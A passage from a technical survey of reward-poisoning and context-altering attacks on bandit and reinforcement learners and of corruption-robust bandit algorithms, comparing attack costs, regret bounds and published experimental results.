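so the attack has to work on it. In each round, the expected probability of pulling the better arm falls by at most $\eta$ times the expected amount by which that arm's reported reward falls short of 1. The arm really pays 1, so the whole shortfall comes from the attacker. The probability starts at 1/2 and has to fall almost to 0, which takes a total expected alteration of about

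$$\frac{1}{2\eta} = \frac{T^\alpha}{2\beta}.$$

An attacker who knew the learning rate would face the same attack cost, so this argument doesn't depend on the attacker's ignorance. A victim-agnostic attacker faces this cost only because its attack must also work on slow learners. For ordinary Exp3 with $\eta = \sqrt{2\log K/(KT)}$, any successful attack on this two-armed problem has a cost of at least about 600 over a million rounds. The minimum grows as $\sqrt T$ even if the attacker knows the algorithm. In the easy case, hiding Exp3 from the attacker therefore doesn't change the growth rate of the attack cost, whereas knowing that the learner is UCB can greatly reduce the cost.

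### Results on Exp3 and a corruption-resistant variant

Ma and Zhou tested two problems with two arms each and averaged the results over ten runs. The better arm always gives a reward of 1, while the target arm always gives 0.5 in one problem and 0 in the other. They attacked Exp3 and ExpRb, a variant by Yang and colleagues that assumes a limit on the attacker's total budget. The table gives the results for a million rounds.

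| Learner | Target pulls (target pays 0.5) | Attack cost | Target pulls (target pays 0) | Attack cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exp3 | 98.5% | 14,500 | 92.4% | 114,000 |
| ExpRb, assumed budget $T^{0.5}$ = 1,000 | 98.3% | 17,300 | 89.7% | 140,000 |
| ExpRb, assumed budget $T^{0.7}$ ≈ 15,800 | 89.7% | 103,000 | 66.5% | 362,000 |
| ExpRb, assumed budget $T^{0.9}$ ≈ 251,000 | 63.2% | 368,000 | 50.7% | 515,000 |

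Without an attack, Exp3 pulled the target in 1.5% of rounds in the first problem and 0.8% in the second. In the second problem, the attack cost was 114,000, of which about 76,000 came from pulls of the better arm and the rest from raising the target's rewards. Of the three tested values of $\epsilon$, 0.25 gave the lowest attack cost, as the theory predicts for $\alpha = 1/2$.

The attack cost is much higher for Exp3 than for UCB. In the first problem, UCB with the bonus $3\sigma\sqrt{\log t/N_i}$ and $\sigma = 1/2$ would pull the better arm only about 120 times under the same attack, so the attack cost would be about 120 instead of 14,500. Exp3 explores more because its guarantee must hold for arbitrary rewards.

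The ExpRb results don't contradict its guarantee, since the attack cost exceeded the assumed budget in every test. The last row is also little evidence of useful robustness. With such a large assumed budget, ExpRb's regret bound exceeds the largest possible regret, and a learner that chose between the two arms with equal probability would pull the target about as often as the 50.7% in the table.

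An adversarial bandit learner can also have low regret and still favor the wrong arm. If one arm gives a reward of $1/\sqrt T in every round and the other gives zero, a learner that always pulls the second arm has a regret of only $\sqrt T$, which is within Exp3's regret bound.

### When arms share a parameter

In a linear bandit, each arm $i$ has a known feature vector $x_i$ and a mean reward $x_i\cdot\theta^*$, where the unknown parameter $\theta^*$ is the same for all arms. LinUCB, a standard algorithm for this problem, estimates $\theta^*$ from the rewards of all the arms and pulls the arm with the highest predicted reward plus an exploration bonus. A false reward for one arm therefore changes the predictions for the others.

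Suppose an article has two features, its shares of sport and politics. On the news site, the better article is all sport, with features $(1,0)$ and a 30% click rate. The target is half sport and half politics, with features $(0.5,0.5)$ and a 20% click rate. These rates correspond to $\theta^* = (0.3,0.1)$. The attacker can delete two thirds of the clicks on the sport article, so its click rate looks like 10%. The learner then sees data that fit $\tilde\theta = (0.1,0.3)$, under which the target still has a 20% click rate and is now the best article.

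The attack becomes impossible if the site adds an article that is all politics, with features $(0,1)$ and a 10% click rate, the lowest of the three. Under any parameter, the predicted click rate of the mixed article is the average of the other two, so it can't be higher than both. LinUCB's bonus for the mixed article is also always smaller than the average of the other two bonuses, so LinUCB will never show the mixed article, whatever false rewards it receives.

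Wang, Xu and Wang (2021), in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?*, give a general condition. After a cheap, successful attack, the learner has pulled the target in almost every round and has mostly received its true rewards. Its estimate must therefore be nearly right about the target, and the attacker can change the parameter only in directions that leave the target's mean as it is. Their test looks for the false parameter $\tilde\theta$ that gives the largest margin $\epsilon$:

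$$\max_{\tilde\theta,\,\epsilon}\ \epsilon \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_\dagger\cdot\tilde\theta = x_\dagger\cdot\theta^*,\qquad x_\dagger\cdot\tilde\theta \ge x_i\cdot\tilde\theta + \epsilon \ \text{ for } i\neq\dagger,\qquad \|\tilde\theta\|_2\le 1.$$

They define a problem as attackable if, for every learner with sublinear regret, some attack with sublinear cost gets the target pulled $T-o(T)$ times. Their Theorem 1 states that a problem is attackable if and only if the largest margin is positive.

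If we ignore the limit on the length of $\tilde\theta$, a target with a positive mean fails the condition exactly when some weighted average of the other arms' vectors equals $c\,x_\dagger$ with $c\ge1$. That average has $c$ times the target's mean reward under every $\tilde\theta$, so some other arm is always at least as good as the target. In an ordinary bandit problem each arm has its own feature, so no such average exists.

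An example in the paper has $c=2$. The target has features $(0,1)$, the other arms have $(1,2)$ and $(-1,2)$, and $\theta^*=(1,1)$, which gives mean rewards of 1, 3 and 1. (Dividing the features by 10 would bring them within the paper's assumed limits.) The other two arms' features average $(0,2)$, twice the target's, so their mean rewards average twice the target's under any parameter vector. The attacker can therefore make the target look best only by making all three means negative, which requires lowering the target's own reward by at least 1 in almost every round. Without the third arm, the attacker could use $\tilde\theta=(-2,1)$, which keeps the target's mean at 1 and lowers the other arm's to 0.

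The theorem is wrong for some problems in which the largest margin is zero. In the example with three arms, if $\theta^*$ is changed to $(1,0)$, the target's mean and the largest margin are both 0. The theorem then implies that no attack on LinUCB can succeed with a sublinear total change to the rewards. But the attacker can report rewards that fit $\tilde\theta=(0,-\rho)$, which gives the target a mean of $-\rho$ and the others $-2\rho$. LinUCB's regret is of order $\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors for every parameter, so it pulls the other arms about $\sqrt T/\rho$ times. With $\rho=T^{-1/4}$, the attacker changes the rewards by about $T^{3/4}$ in total, which is sublinear. The proof fails because it assumes that small changes spread over the target's own rewards are negligible.

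### How much must an attacker know about a linear learner?

An attacker who knows $\theta^*$ doesn't need to know the algorithm. The attacker picks a suitable $\tilde\theta$ and replaces each non-target reward with $x_i\cdot\tilde\theta$ plus noise. As with the oracle attack on ordinary bandits, any learner with sublinear regret then chooses the target arm in all but a sublinear number of rounds.

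For an attacker who doesn't know $\theta^*$, Wang, Xu and Wang propose an attack in two stages:

1. For the first $T_1$ rounds, the attacker reports rewards from an invented parameter under which the target is clearly best. The learner pulls the target often, and the attacker records its true rewards.
2. The attacker estimates the target's mean from these rewards and runs the attackability test. If the problem passes, the attacker chooses $\tilde\theta$ to match the estimate and alters only the non-target rewards from then on. There is one exception. At the target's first pull in this stage, the attacker reports a single large correction that cancels the false rewards from the first stage.

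A longer first stage gives a better estimate but leaves the learner with more false data to overcome. Against LinUCB, the best length is $T_1=\sqrt T$, and the attack's total corruption is of order $T^{3/4}$ up to logarithmic factors. Robust Phase Elimination, which Bogunovic and colleagues introduced in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020), is more sensitive to the length of the first stage. Against it, the best length is $T_1=T^{2/5}$, and the total corruption rises to $T^{4/5}$. This exceeds the $o(\sqrt T)$ corruption that the algorithm can withstand, so the attack doesn't contradict its guarantee.

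The attacker needs to know enough about the algorithm to choose $T_1$. But with $T_1=T^{2/5}$, the bound for LinUCB is also of order $T^{4/5}$, so the same $T_1$ works for both algorithms. Wang, Xu and Wang leave open whether a single attack can work on every learner with sublinear regret when the attacker doesn't know $\theta^*$.

The correction would be hard to hide or even to carry out on a real site. In a run of a million rounds, the first stage lasts 1,000 rounds, so if the invented parameter overstated the target's mean by 0.5, the correction would be about −500. The paper also acknowledges that a learner could detect the change between the two stages.

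In some problems, the attacker's knowledge of the environment matters more than its knowledge of the algorithm. *Adversarial Attacks on Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandits* (Balasubramanian, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies learners that choose a set of items in each round, such as the roads that make up a route, and see an outcome for each item. The attacker sets the outcomes of all items outside the target set to 0. This works if the target set is still better than every other set after the change. The paper calls a problem attackable only if the attack cost stays polynomial in the number of items, because the number of possible sets can be exponential. It constructs a problem that is attackable if the attacker knows the environment in advance, but not otherwise.

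### Learners that see a context

A contextual bandit learner sees information about each visitor, called the context, before choosing an arm. *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (Garcelon, Tarbouriech and colleagues, 2020) studies the case where each arm has its own parameter $\theta_i$ and its mean reward for a visitor with context $x$ is $\theta_i\cdot x$. A false reward for one arm doesn't affect the predictions for the others, so the obstacle from linear bandits doesn't arise.

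The attacker replaces every non-target reward with random noise with mean 0. The target's mean reward is positive for every visitor, so the target becomes the best arm for all of them. The altered rewards still fit a linear model with fixed parameters, so any learner with sublinear regret ends up choosing the target in almost every round, and the total corruption grows sublinearly. The attacker needs to know the noise level but not the algorithm. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* points out that this attack fails if the target's mean is negative, in which case the attacker has to use a value below 0.

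Garcelon and colleagues also point out the gap in ACE's proof. Their own adaptive version of ACE has no general proof either, but it keeps a margin by pushing each non-target arm's mean reward down to at most $1-\gamma$ times the target's lowest plausible mean, for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

The experiments tested both attacks on LinUCB, LinTS (a linear version of Thompson sampling), epsilon-greedy and Exp4, a relative of Exp3 that chooses among the recommendations of several experts. In a million rounds on synthetic data, each learner pulled the target more than 99.4% of the time on average under the adaptive attack and more than 97.8% under the noise attack. On ratings of jokes and films, the overall average was above 94%, and the lowest figure, for LinTS under the noise attack, was above 77%.

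The abstract gives the total cost as $O(\log T)$, but the bound for LinUCB under the noise attack grows as $(\log T)^2$.

### Altering the context instead of the reward

Garcelon and colleagues also consider an attacker who can change only the context the learner sees. This attacker needs much more knowledge. They must know that the learner is LinUCB, be able to work out the learner's next pull, and know a number $\nu>0$ such that for every visitor some target arm has a mean reward of at least $\nu$.

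Whenever LinUCB is about to pull a non-target arm, the attacker multiplies the context by $2/\nu$. The visitor's true context still determines the reward, so LinUCB records an ordinary reward for a very large context and estimates a small parameter for the arm. With $\nu=0.2$, the factor is 10, and an article with a 30% click rate appears to have a 3% click rate. If the enlarged contexts stay within the permitted range, the paper proves a bound of order $(\log T)^3$ on the attack cost.

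In the test, 30% of the arms were targets, and the attacker knew the exact lower bound on their rewards. The table shows how often each learner pulled a target arm in a million rounds, without and with the attack.

| Learner | Synthetic data | Joke ratings | Film ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB | 28.9% → 98.6% | 26.6% → 98.4% | 31.1% → 99.6% |
| Epsilon-greedy | 25.7% → 89.7% | 25.9% → 99.9% | 31.8% → 99.9% |
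| LinTS | 27.2% → 30.9% | 26.1% → 97.3% | 33.2% → 98.8% |

The proof doesn't cover the two randomised learners because the attacker can't predict their pulls. Even so, the attack failed only against LinTS on synthetic data.

An attacker who has infected one visitor's computer may be able to change only that visitor's context, and also needs full access to the learner's parameters. For LinUCB, the attack is possible at a given moment if and only if some plausible parameter of a target arm lies outside the convex hull of the other arms' plausible parameters, meaning that it is not a weighted average of them. An attacker who could search for the exact best change made LinUCB choose the target for that visitor 88.3% of the time on synthetic data and over 99.9% on the two rating datasets. The total change to the contexts grows linearly with time because the attacker has to change the context repeatedly.

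More recent work drops the need to know the algorithm. Telikani and Gandomi (2026), in *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits* (also titled *Learning to Attack*, mentioned earlier), attack learners that predict rewards with a neural network. Their attacker, which sees neither the rewards nor the network, proceeds as follows:

1. It watches the learner's choices and trains its own model to imitate them. It retrains this model regularly because the learner keeps changing.
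2. It picks rounds in which an attack seems likely to succeed, do a lot of harm and escape notice.
3. It uses a second bandit algorithm to decide how much weight to give to success and how much to stealth.
4. It computes small changes to the features that make its model prefer a bad arm, and shows the altered features to the learner.

Telikani and Gandomi ran the attack for 5,000 rounds with a standard budget of 200. On Yelp restaurant reviews, it succeeded in 78.8% of attempts against NeuralUCB, 66.0% against NeuralTS, which applies Thompson sampling to a neural network, and 53.4% against R-NeuralUCB, which is designed to resist corruption. They report that the attack caused 2.8 times as much regret as earlier attacks. The attack doesn't take lasting control of the learner, because the target changes from round to round and the budget covers 4% of the rounds.

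The paper's theoretical bound on the learner's regret is less convincing. It grows with the difference between the true reward gap and the largest change in rewards that the altered features could imitate. If the learner predicts accurately, a positive difference means that the altered features can't reverse the ranking of the two arms, but the paper interprets it as a sign that the attacker can close the gap.

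### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the learner's actions also affect the situations it faces next. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes U2, an attack on a series of learners in which the attacker knows neither their algorithms nor their environment. The attacker first gives the learners coin-flip rewards so that they explore, then uses what it observes to steer later learners. The average attack cost is close to that of an attacker who knows the environment. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) extends the attackability test for linear bandits to reinforcement learning, but its support for attacks without knowledge of the environment is mainly experimental.

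## Which algorithms withstand an attacker with a limited budget?

Lykouris and colleagues published an algorithm whose regret stays low while an attacker alters its rewards, and many papers have since improved on it. The algorithm appeared a year before Liu and Shroff concluded that any bandit algorithm that has low regret without an attack is vulnerable to reward poisoning.

Much of the conflict comes from the timing of the attack. Zeng and colleagues note that papers on robust algorithms typically assume a weak attacker, who chooses the false rewards before the learner picks an arm, while papers on attacks assume a strong attacker, who chooses them afterwards. The rest comes from the learner's clean regret, which is its regret when nobody attacks. Even a strong attacker needs a budget that grows with this regret, so a learner with higher clean regret can withstand a larger budget.

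Here $\Delta_i$ is the gap between the best arm and arm $i$, $\Delta$ is the smallest gap, and sums run over the suboptimal arms. For a weak attacker, the budget $C$ is the sum over rounds of the largest change prepared for any arm. Regret bounds omit constants unless otherwise stated.

### A learner that knows the budget

The simplest defence modifies active arm elimination, a close relative of UCB. Active arm elimination pulls all remaining arms in turn and permanently drops an arm once its confidence interval lies entirely below another arm's. An attacker can make the learner drop the best arm by falsifying the first few rewards, on the order of $\log T$ of them.

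If the learner knows an upper limit $C$ on the budget, it can widen its intervals to allow for the attack. A total alteration of $C$ moves the average of $n$ rewards by at most $C/n$, so Lykouris and colleagues use the radius

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2KT/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{C}{n}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every interval contains its arm's true mean, however the attacker spends its budget. The argument doesn't depend on when the attacker acts, so it also covers strong attackers. Wang and colleagues, the group behind *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, analyse the method for that case and call it SE-WR, for successive elimination with wide confidence radius:

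1. Start with all $K$ arms as candidates.
2. Pull every candidate once and update its average.
3. Drop each candidate whose average is more than two radii below the highest average.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until round $T$.

The learner drops arm $i$ by the time each candidate has about $64\log(2KT/\delta)/\Delta_i^2 + 8C/\Delta_i$ pulls. Each pull of arm $i$ costs $\Delta_i$ in regret, which cancels one factor of the gap, and the total regret is of order

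$$\sum_i\frac{\log T}{\Delta_i} + KC.$$

The main theorem of Lykouris and colleagues on this method has $C/\Delta_i$ for each arm in place of $C$. Wang and colleagues present removing the gap $\Delta_i$ as an improvement, although Lykouris and colleagues already mention in their discussion that this is possible.

Suppose there are two arms with a gap of 0.5 and a million rounds. Ignoring constants, the usual regret without an attack, $(K/\Delta)\log T$, is about 55, and protection against a budget of 1,000 adds $KC = 2{,}000$. The learner incurs most of this added regret even if nobody attacks. If it applies the elimination rule exactly, with $\delta = K/T$ and averages equal to the true means, it pulls the worse arm about 5,600 times before dropping it, for a regret of 2,800. An attacker who uses the whole budget to make the arms look alike raises this to about 7,900 pulls and a regret of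 3,950.

If the attacker's budget is larger than the learner assumed, the guarantee no longer applies and the regret can be linear.

### Running a slow copy at random

Lykouris and colleagues also wanted a learner whose protection worsens its performance only when someone attacks. Their learner runs two copies of active arm elimination, using the slow copy with probability $1/C$ in each round and the fast copy otherwise. A weak attacker doesn't know which copy will receive a reward, so only about $1/C$ of the total alteration reaches the slow copy, or roughly 1 on average. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the alteration reaching it while it is still eliminating arms is at most $\ln(1/\delta)+3$, and slightly wider confidence intervals are enough to account for that. Whenever the slow copy drops an arm, the fast copy must drop it too.

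For an unknown budget, the learner runs about $\log T$ copies and uses copy $\ell$ with probability $2^{-\ell}$. Any copy with $2^\ell \ge C$ is slow enough to be reliable, and the learner doesn't need to know which copies these are. The regret is of order

$$\sum_i \frac{KC\log T + \log T}{\Delta_i}\,\log T,$$

if we write $\log T$ for all the logarithmic factors. The budget multiplies the clean regret here, which makes the bound weak at realistic horizons. Against a budget of 1,000, the first reliable copy is the tenth, which gets about 977 of a million rounds. To drop the worse of two arms with a gap of 0.5, it needs about 1,000.

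Choosing randomly among copies gives much less protection against a strong attacker, who sees which arm was pulled. Once the fast copies have dropped the best arm, only slower copies pull it, so the attacker can alter exactly the rewards that would correct the mistake.

### BARBAR and the factor K

*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* introduces BARBAR, a simpler algorithm in which the budget adds to the clean regret instead of multiplying it. BARBAR never drops an arm. It works in epochs of increasing length:

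1. At the end of each epoch, the learner estimates every arm's gap from that epoch's rewards alone. In epoch $m$ it never sets an estimate below $2^{-m}$.
2. In the next epoch it plans $\lambda/\hat\Delta_i^2$ pulls of arm $i$, where $\hat\Delta_i$ is the estimated gap and $\lambda$ grows with the logarithm of the required confidence.
3. It draws the arm in each round at random, with probabilities proportional to these planned numbers.

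The random draws prevent a weak attacker from concentrating its alterations on the few pulls of a rarely chosen arm. The learner also discards old rewards, so false data directly affect only one later epoch, although the resulting estimates have a small, shrinking influence after that. The regret is of order

$$KC + \sum_i\frac{\log^2 T}{\Delta_i}.$$

An attacker can make BARBAR incur the factor $K$ in its regret bound. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the others always give 0. Late in the run, almost every pull in an epoch goes to the good arm. An attacker who sets that arm's reward to 0 throughout one epoch makes all the arms look equally good. BARBAR then gives every arm as many pulls as the best arm would have received, so the next epoch is about $K$ times as long as it should be, and its regret is of order $(K-1)C$.

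BARBAR also has large constants. For two arms and $\delta = 0.05$, $\lambda$ is about 9,000, so the first epoch alone lasts about 18,000 rounds. With a gap of 0.5 and no noise or attack, BARBAR would pull the worse arm about 126,000 times in a million rounds, while UCB with the bonus $3\sigma\sqrt{\log t/n}$ and $\sigma = 1/2$ would pull it about 124 times.

Hu and Chen (2025), in *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits*, remove the factor $K$ by fixing the epoch lengths in advance. Their algorithm, BARBAT, gives all surplus rounds in an epoch to the arm that looked best in the previous one. If that arm is worse than the best arm by $\Delta_i$, the attacker must usually have used an amount of its budget proportional to $\Delta_i$ times the length of the previous epoch, and the resulting regret is at most a constant multiple of that amount. The total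 regret is of order $C + \sum_i \log T\,\log(KT)/\Delta_i$, plus a term that doesn't grow with $T$.

### Tsallis-INF and the best bound for weak attackers

One $\log T$ remains to be removed. Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, did this with an algorithm that they designed to have the best possible regret on both fixed reward distributions and arbitrary rewards, without knowing which it faces. It is a relative of Exp3. It keeps an estimate $\hat L_i$ of each arm's total loss, where a round's loss is 1 minus the reward. After each pull, it divides the observed loss by the probability of that pull and adds the result to the estimate. It then pulls arm $i$ with probability

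$$p_i = \frac{4}{\eta_t^2\,(\hat L_i - x)^2},$$

where $\eta_t$ is of order $1/\sqrt t$ and the learner chooses $x$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. A refined version subtracts a constant from the loss before dividing, which reduces the noise.

Here an arm's probability falls as the inverse square of its estimated loss, rather than exponentially as in Exp3. After $t$ rounds, a worse arm's total loss is about $\Delta_i t$ higher than the best arm's. With $\eta_t = 4/\sqrt t$ and no noise, its probability is then about $1/(4\Delta_i^2 t)$. Summing over $T$ rounds gives about $\log T/(4\Delta_i^2)$ pulls, so the learner explores at the logarithmic rate without estimating any gap.

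The proof of robustness is short. Let $R$ be the regret counted in true rewards and $\tilde R$ the regret counted in altered rewards. Let $p_{t,i}$ be the average probability of pulling arm $i$ in round $t$. Whatever rewards a weak attacker prepares, Tsallis-INF satisfies

$$\tilde R \le B\sum_{t=1}^T\sum_i\sqrt{\frac{p_{t,i}}{t}} + D$$

with $B = 5/4$ and a remainder $D$ of order $K\log T$. The attacker can make the two kinds of regret differ by at most $2C$, so $R \le \tilde R + 2C$. Since $R = \sum_t\sum_i\Delta_i p_{t,i}$, it follows that

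$$R = 2R - R \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^T\sum_i\left(2B\sqrt{\frac{p_{t,i}}{t}} - \Delta_i p_{t,i}\right) + 4C + 2D.$$

The expression in brackets is never larger than $B^2/(\Delta_i t)$, whatever the probability is. The whole sum is therefore at most about $B^2\sum_i\log T/\Delta_i$, and the regret is of order

$$C + \sum_i\frac{\log T}{\Delta_i}$$

when the remainder is of the same or lower order. The proof requires a unique best arm, although Zimmert and Seldin saw no harm from ties in their experiments.

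*Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits* (Masoudian and Seldin, 2021) refines the logarithm in the algorithm's regret bound and gives all the constants. For two arms, a gap of 0.5 and a million rounds, its theorem implies that regret, measured in true rewards, is at most about $843 + 4C$, where $C$ is the attacker's budget. An attacker with a budget of 1,000 can therefore raise the regret to at most about 4,800, even though the learner doesn't know the budget.

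Both papers state a regret bound that grows only with the square root of $C$. *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (Liu, Wang and Fang, 2025) explains that this bound applies to regret computed from the altered rewards, and that computing regret from the true rewards adds a term of order $C$.

No algorithm can avoid this linear term. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. In each of the first $2C$ rounds, the attacker tosses a coin and swaps the two rewards on heads. The expected total alteration is $C$. The two arms look identical to the learner during these rounds, so it can only guess and loses about $C$, even if it knows $C$ in advance.

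The table compares the guarantees when the learner doesn't know the budget.

| Algorithm | Regret against a weak attacker |
|---|---|
| Multi-layer elimination of Lykouris and colleagues | $KC\sum_i\log^2T/\Delta_i$ |
| BARBAR | $KC + \sum_i\log^2T/\Delta_i$ |
| BARBAT | $C + \sum_i\log^2T/\Delta_i$ |
| SAMBA, as analysed by Liu and colleagues | $C/\Delta + K\log T/\Delta$ |
| Tsallis-INF | $C + \sum_i\log T/\Delta_i$ |
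| Lower bound for any algorithm with low clean regret | $C + \sum_i\log T/\Delta_i$ |

Tsallis-INF has the best bound, which can be improved only by constant factors, but the other recent algorithms have practical advantages. Tsallis-INF must solve a small optimisation problem in every round, while BARBAT updates its probabilities only once per epoch and extends to learners that work in batches or in teams. SAMBA needs only a few additions and multiplications per round. It stores only its current probabilities, so a false reward affects them once, and the effect is undone after a number of rounds proportional to the size of the alteration. SAMBA is asymptotically optimal, as Liu and colleagues claim, only when the gap $\Delta$ is fixed, because its bound contains $C/\Delta$. Its learning rate must also stay below a limit that depends on $\Delta$, which the learner doesn't know.

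### Why the same guarantee fails against a strong attacker

The proof for Tsallis-INF assumes that the attacker's budget also covers false rewards for arms that the learner doesn't pull. Suppose that two arms have mean rewards of 1 and 0.5, and that a strong attacker sets the better arm's reward to 0 whenever the learner pulls it. The learner then faces an ordinary bandit problem in which the worse arm appears better by 0.5. Over a million rounds, its regret on that problem is at most about 843, so on average it pulls the better arm at most about 1,690 times, and the attacker uses at most about 1,690 of its budget. The learner's true regret is close to 500,000, the largest possible.

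To produce the same false rewards, a weak attacker would have to set the better arm's reward to 0 in each of the million rounds. With a budget of 1,690, it can cause regret of at most about 7,600.

Wang and colleagues prove that the two cases differ for every algorithm, even when the learner knows the budget $C$. Suppose there are $K$ arms without noise, one of which gives a small reward $\epsilon$ while the rest give 0. A strong attacker can report 0 whenever the learner pulls the good arm. Each false report uses $\epsilon$ of the budget, so the attacker can hide that arm for $C/\epsilon$ pulls. The learner doesn't know which arm is good, so it has to pull about half of them that many times each before it is likely to find out. This takes about $KC/(2\epsilon)$ rounds and loses $\epsilon$ in each, which gives a regret of order $KC$. SE-WR's bound therefore has the right order. The 2025 version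 of the paper credits this lower bound to *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, which proves the equivalent result for linear bandits, with the number of features $d$ in place of $K$.

A weak attacker must use $\epsilon$ of its budget $C$ in every round, so it can hide the good arm for only $C/\epsilon$ rounds and cause a regret of $C$. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* sketches an elimination algorithm that adds only this order of regret to the clean regret when the learner knows the budget. With two arms, the difference between $KC$ and $C$ hardly matters. The gap between the regret bound and $C$ is much larger when the learner doesn't know the budget.

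### Strong attackers with an unknown budget

Wang and colleagues build two algorithms for this case out of SE-WR. The first, PE-WR, repeats the elimination in phases and assumes a smaller budget each time:

1. The first phase has $K$ rounds, and each later phase is twice as long as the one before.
2. In phase $h$, the learner assumes a budget of $\min\{\sqrt T/K,\ 2^{H-h-1}\}$, where $H$ is about $\log_2T$. The assumed budget therefore starts at $\sqrt T/K$ and later halves with every phase.
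3. The learner pulls the remaining arms equally often, using only the current phase's rewards, and eliminates arms at the end of the phase as SE-WR does. An eliminated arm never returns.

With two arms and a million rounds, the learner assumes a budget of 500 in the first ten phases. The assumed budget then falls to 256, 128 and so on, down to 1 in the last phase, which takes up nearly half the run.

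The learner is most cautious at the beginning because an early mistake would affect more of the run. If the true budget is $C$, the assumption is too low only in about the last $\log_2 C$ phases. In a phase of length $L$, the learner can then lose the best arm, but only if some remaining arm is within about $2KC/L$ of it. The rounds still to come number at most about $CL$, so the mistake costs a regret of order

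$$\frac{KC}{L}\cdot CL = KC^2.$$

PE-WR's total regret is of order $\sqrt{KT} + KC^2$, up to logarithmic factors. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* had already used decreasing assumptions of this kind for linear bandits. Its general bound would be $K\sqrt{KT} + K^2C^2$ when applied to $K$ separate arms, so PE-WR improves both terms by a factor of $K$.

The second algorithm, MS-SE-WR, tries many assumptions about the attacker's budget at once. It uses SE-WR-Stop, a variant of SE-WR that stops eliminating arms after a certain number of pulls and divides the remaining rounds equally among the arms that are left. The regret bound of SE-WR-Stop no longer depends on the gaps, because any arm that is left must be nearly as good as the best. With a known budget, the regret is of order $\sqrt{KT\log T} + KC$ or $\sqrt{KT(\log T + C)}$, depending on the stopping rule. The second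 bound is usually written as $\sqrt{KTC}$, up to logarithmic factors.

MS-SE-WR then works as follows:

1. Create about $\log_2T$ copies of SE-WR-Stop that assume budgets of 2, 4, 8 and so on.
2. In each round, let a higher-level bandit algorithm choose which copy picks the arm.
3. Give the resulting reward to both that copy and the higher-level algorithm, which gradually learns which copy does best.

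With a higher-level algorithm called CORRAL, the regret is of order $KC\sqrt T$. With Exp3.P, a variant of Exp3, it is of order $\sqrt{KC}\,T^{2/3}$. (The theorem in the preprint swaps the two names, but the lemma it relies on gives this assignment.)

| Is the budget known? | Budget adds to the regret | Budget multiplies the regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | $(K/\Delta)\log T + KC$ | $\sqrt{KTC}$ |
| No | $\sqrt{KT} + KC^2$ | $KC\sqrt T$ or $\sqrt{KC}\,T^{2/3}$ |

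Among the bounds in the last column, only $\sqrt{KC}\,T^{2/3}$, for an unknown budget, is a useful improvement. It is smaller than the bound for PE-WR once $C$ exceeds roughly $T^{4/9}$. The other bound for an unknown budget, $KC\sqrt T$, is smaller than $KC^2$ only if $C > \sqrt T$, and then both exceed the largest possible regret. The same problem arises when the budget is known, because $\sqrt{KTC}$ is smaller than $KC$ only if $KC > T$. The $\sqrt{KTC}$ bound is mainly a building block for MS-SE-WR.

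In the example with two arms, a gap of 0.5 and a million rounds, $\sqrt{KT}$ is about 1,400, compared with a usual clean regret of 55. Without constants, the $KC^2$ term pushes the guarantee for PE-WR past 500,000, the largest regret possible with this gap, when $C$ is about 500, and past $T$ when $C$ is near 700. The bound $\sqrt{KC}\,T^{2/3}$ stays below 500,000 until $C$ reaches 1,250, but it is already 14,000 at $C = 1$. With a known budget of 1,000, a learner's guarantee would be about 2,055.

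Wang and colleagues also tested their algorithms against Jun and colleagues' attack, which ran until it used up its budget. Wang's algorithms had lower regret than earlier ones in most cases, especially when the attacker's budget was large.

### Low clean regret makes a learner cheaper to attack

A better algorithm can't fix the poor bounds for an unknown budget, because an attacker who doesn't know the algorithm relies on the learner's low clean regret, as ACE does. That regret limits the number of non-target pulls, as an earlier section showed. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the attacker changes the reward of each of these pulls by at most 1, so the total change is roughly the clean regret divided by the apparent gap.

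Two learners from the earlier examples show the relation. The arms again have mean rewards of 1 and 0.5. The attacker sets every reward from the better arm to 0, so the gap between the arms is 0.5 both before and after the attack.

| Learner | Clean regret in a million rounds | Attack cost |
|---|---|---|
| UCB, $\sigma = 1/2$ | 62 | 124 |
| SE-WR, assuming a budget of 1,000 | 2,800 | 5,600 |

Attacking SE-WR takes 45 times as large a budget, but SE-WR's regret without an attack is also 45 times as high. SE-WR tests the worse arm for longer, so the attacker has to falsify the better arm's rewards for longer. The attack uses more than the budget of 1,000 that SE-WR is set up to withstand, so it doesn't contradict SE-WR's guarantee.

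*Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* uses this relation to derive a lower bound that holds for every algorithm. If a learner's regret without an attack is at most $R_0 \le T/16$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, then there is a bandit problem in which an attacker with a budget of $2R_0$ forces linear regret, also with probability at least $1-\delta$.

Two two-armed problems show how an attacker with a limited budget can defeat a learner whose regret is at most $R_0$ without an attack. The first arm has a mean of 0.5 in both problems, while the second has a mean of 0.25 in one and 0.75 in the other. In the first problem, the learner can pull the second arm at most $4R_0$ times, since each pull adds 0.25 to its regret. In the other problem, the attacker subtracts 0.5 from every reward of the second arm. The learner can't distinguish this from the first problem, so it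 again pulls that arm at most $4R_0$ times, and the attacker uses at most $2R_0$ of its budget. But the second arm is now the better one, so if $4R_0$ is at most a quarter of all rounds, the learner loses 0.25 per round in at least three quarters of them.

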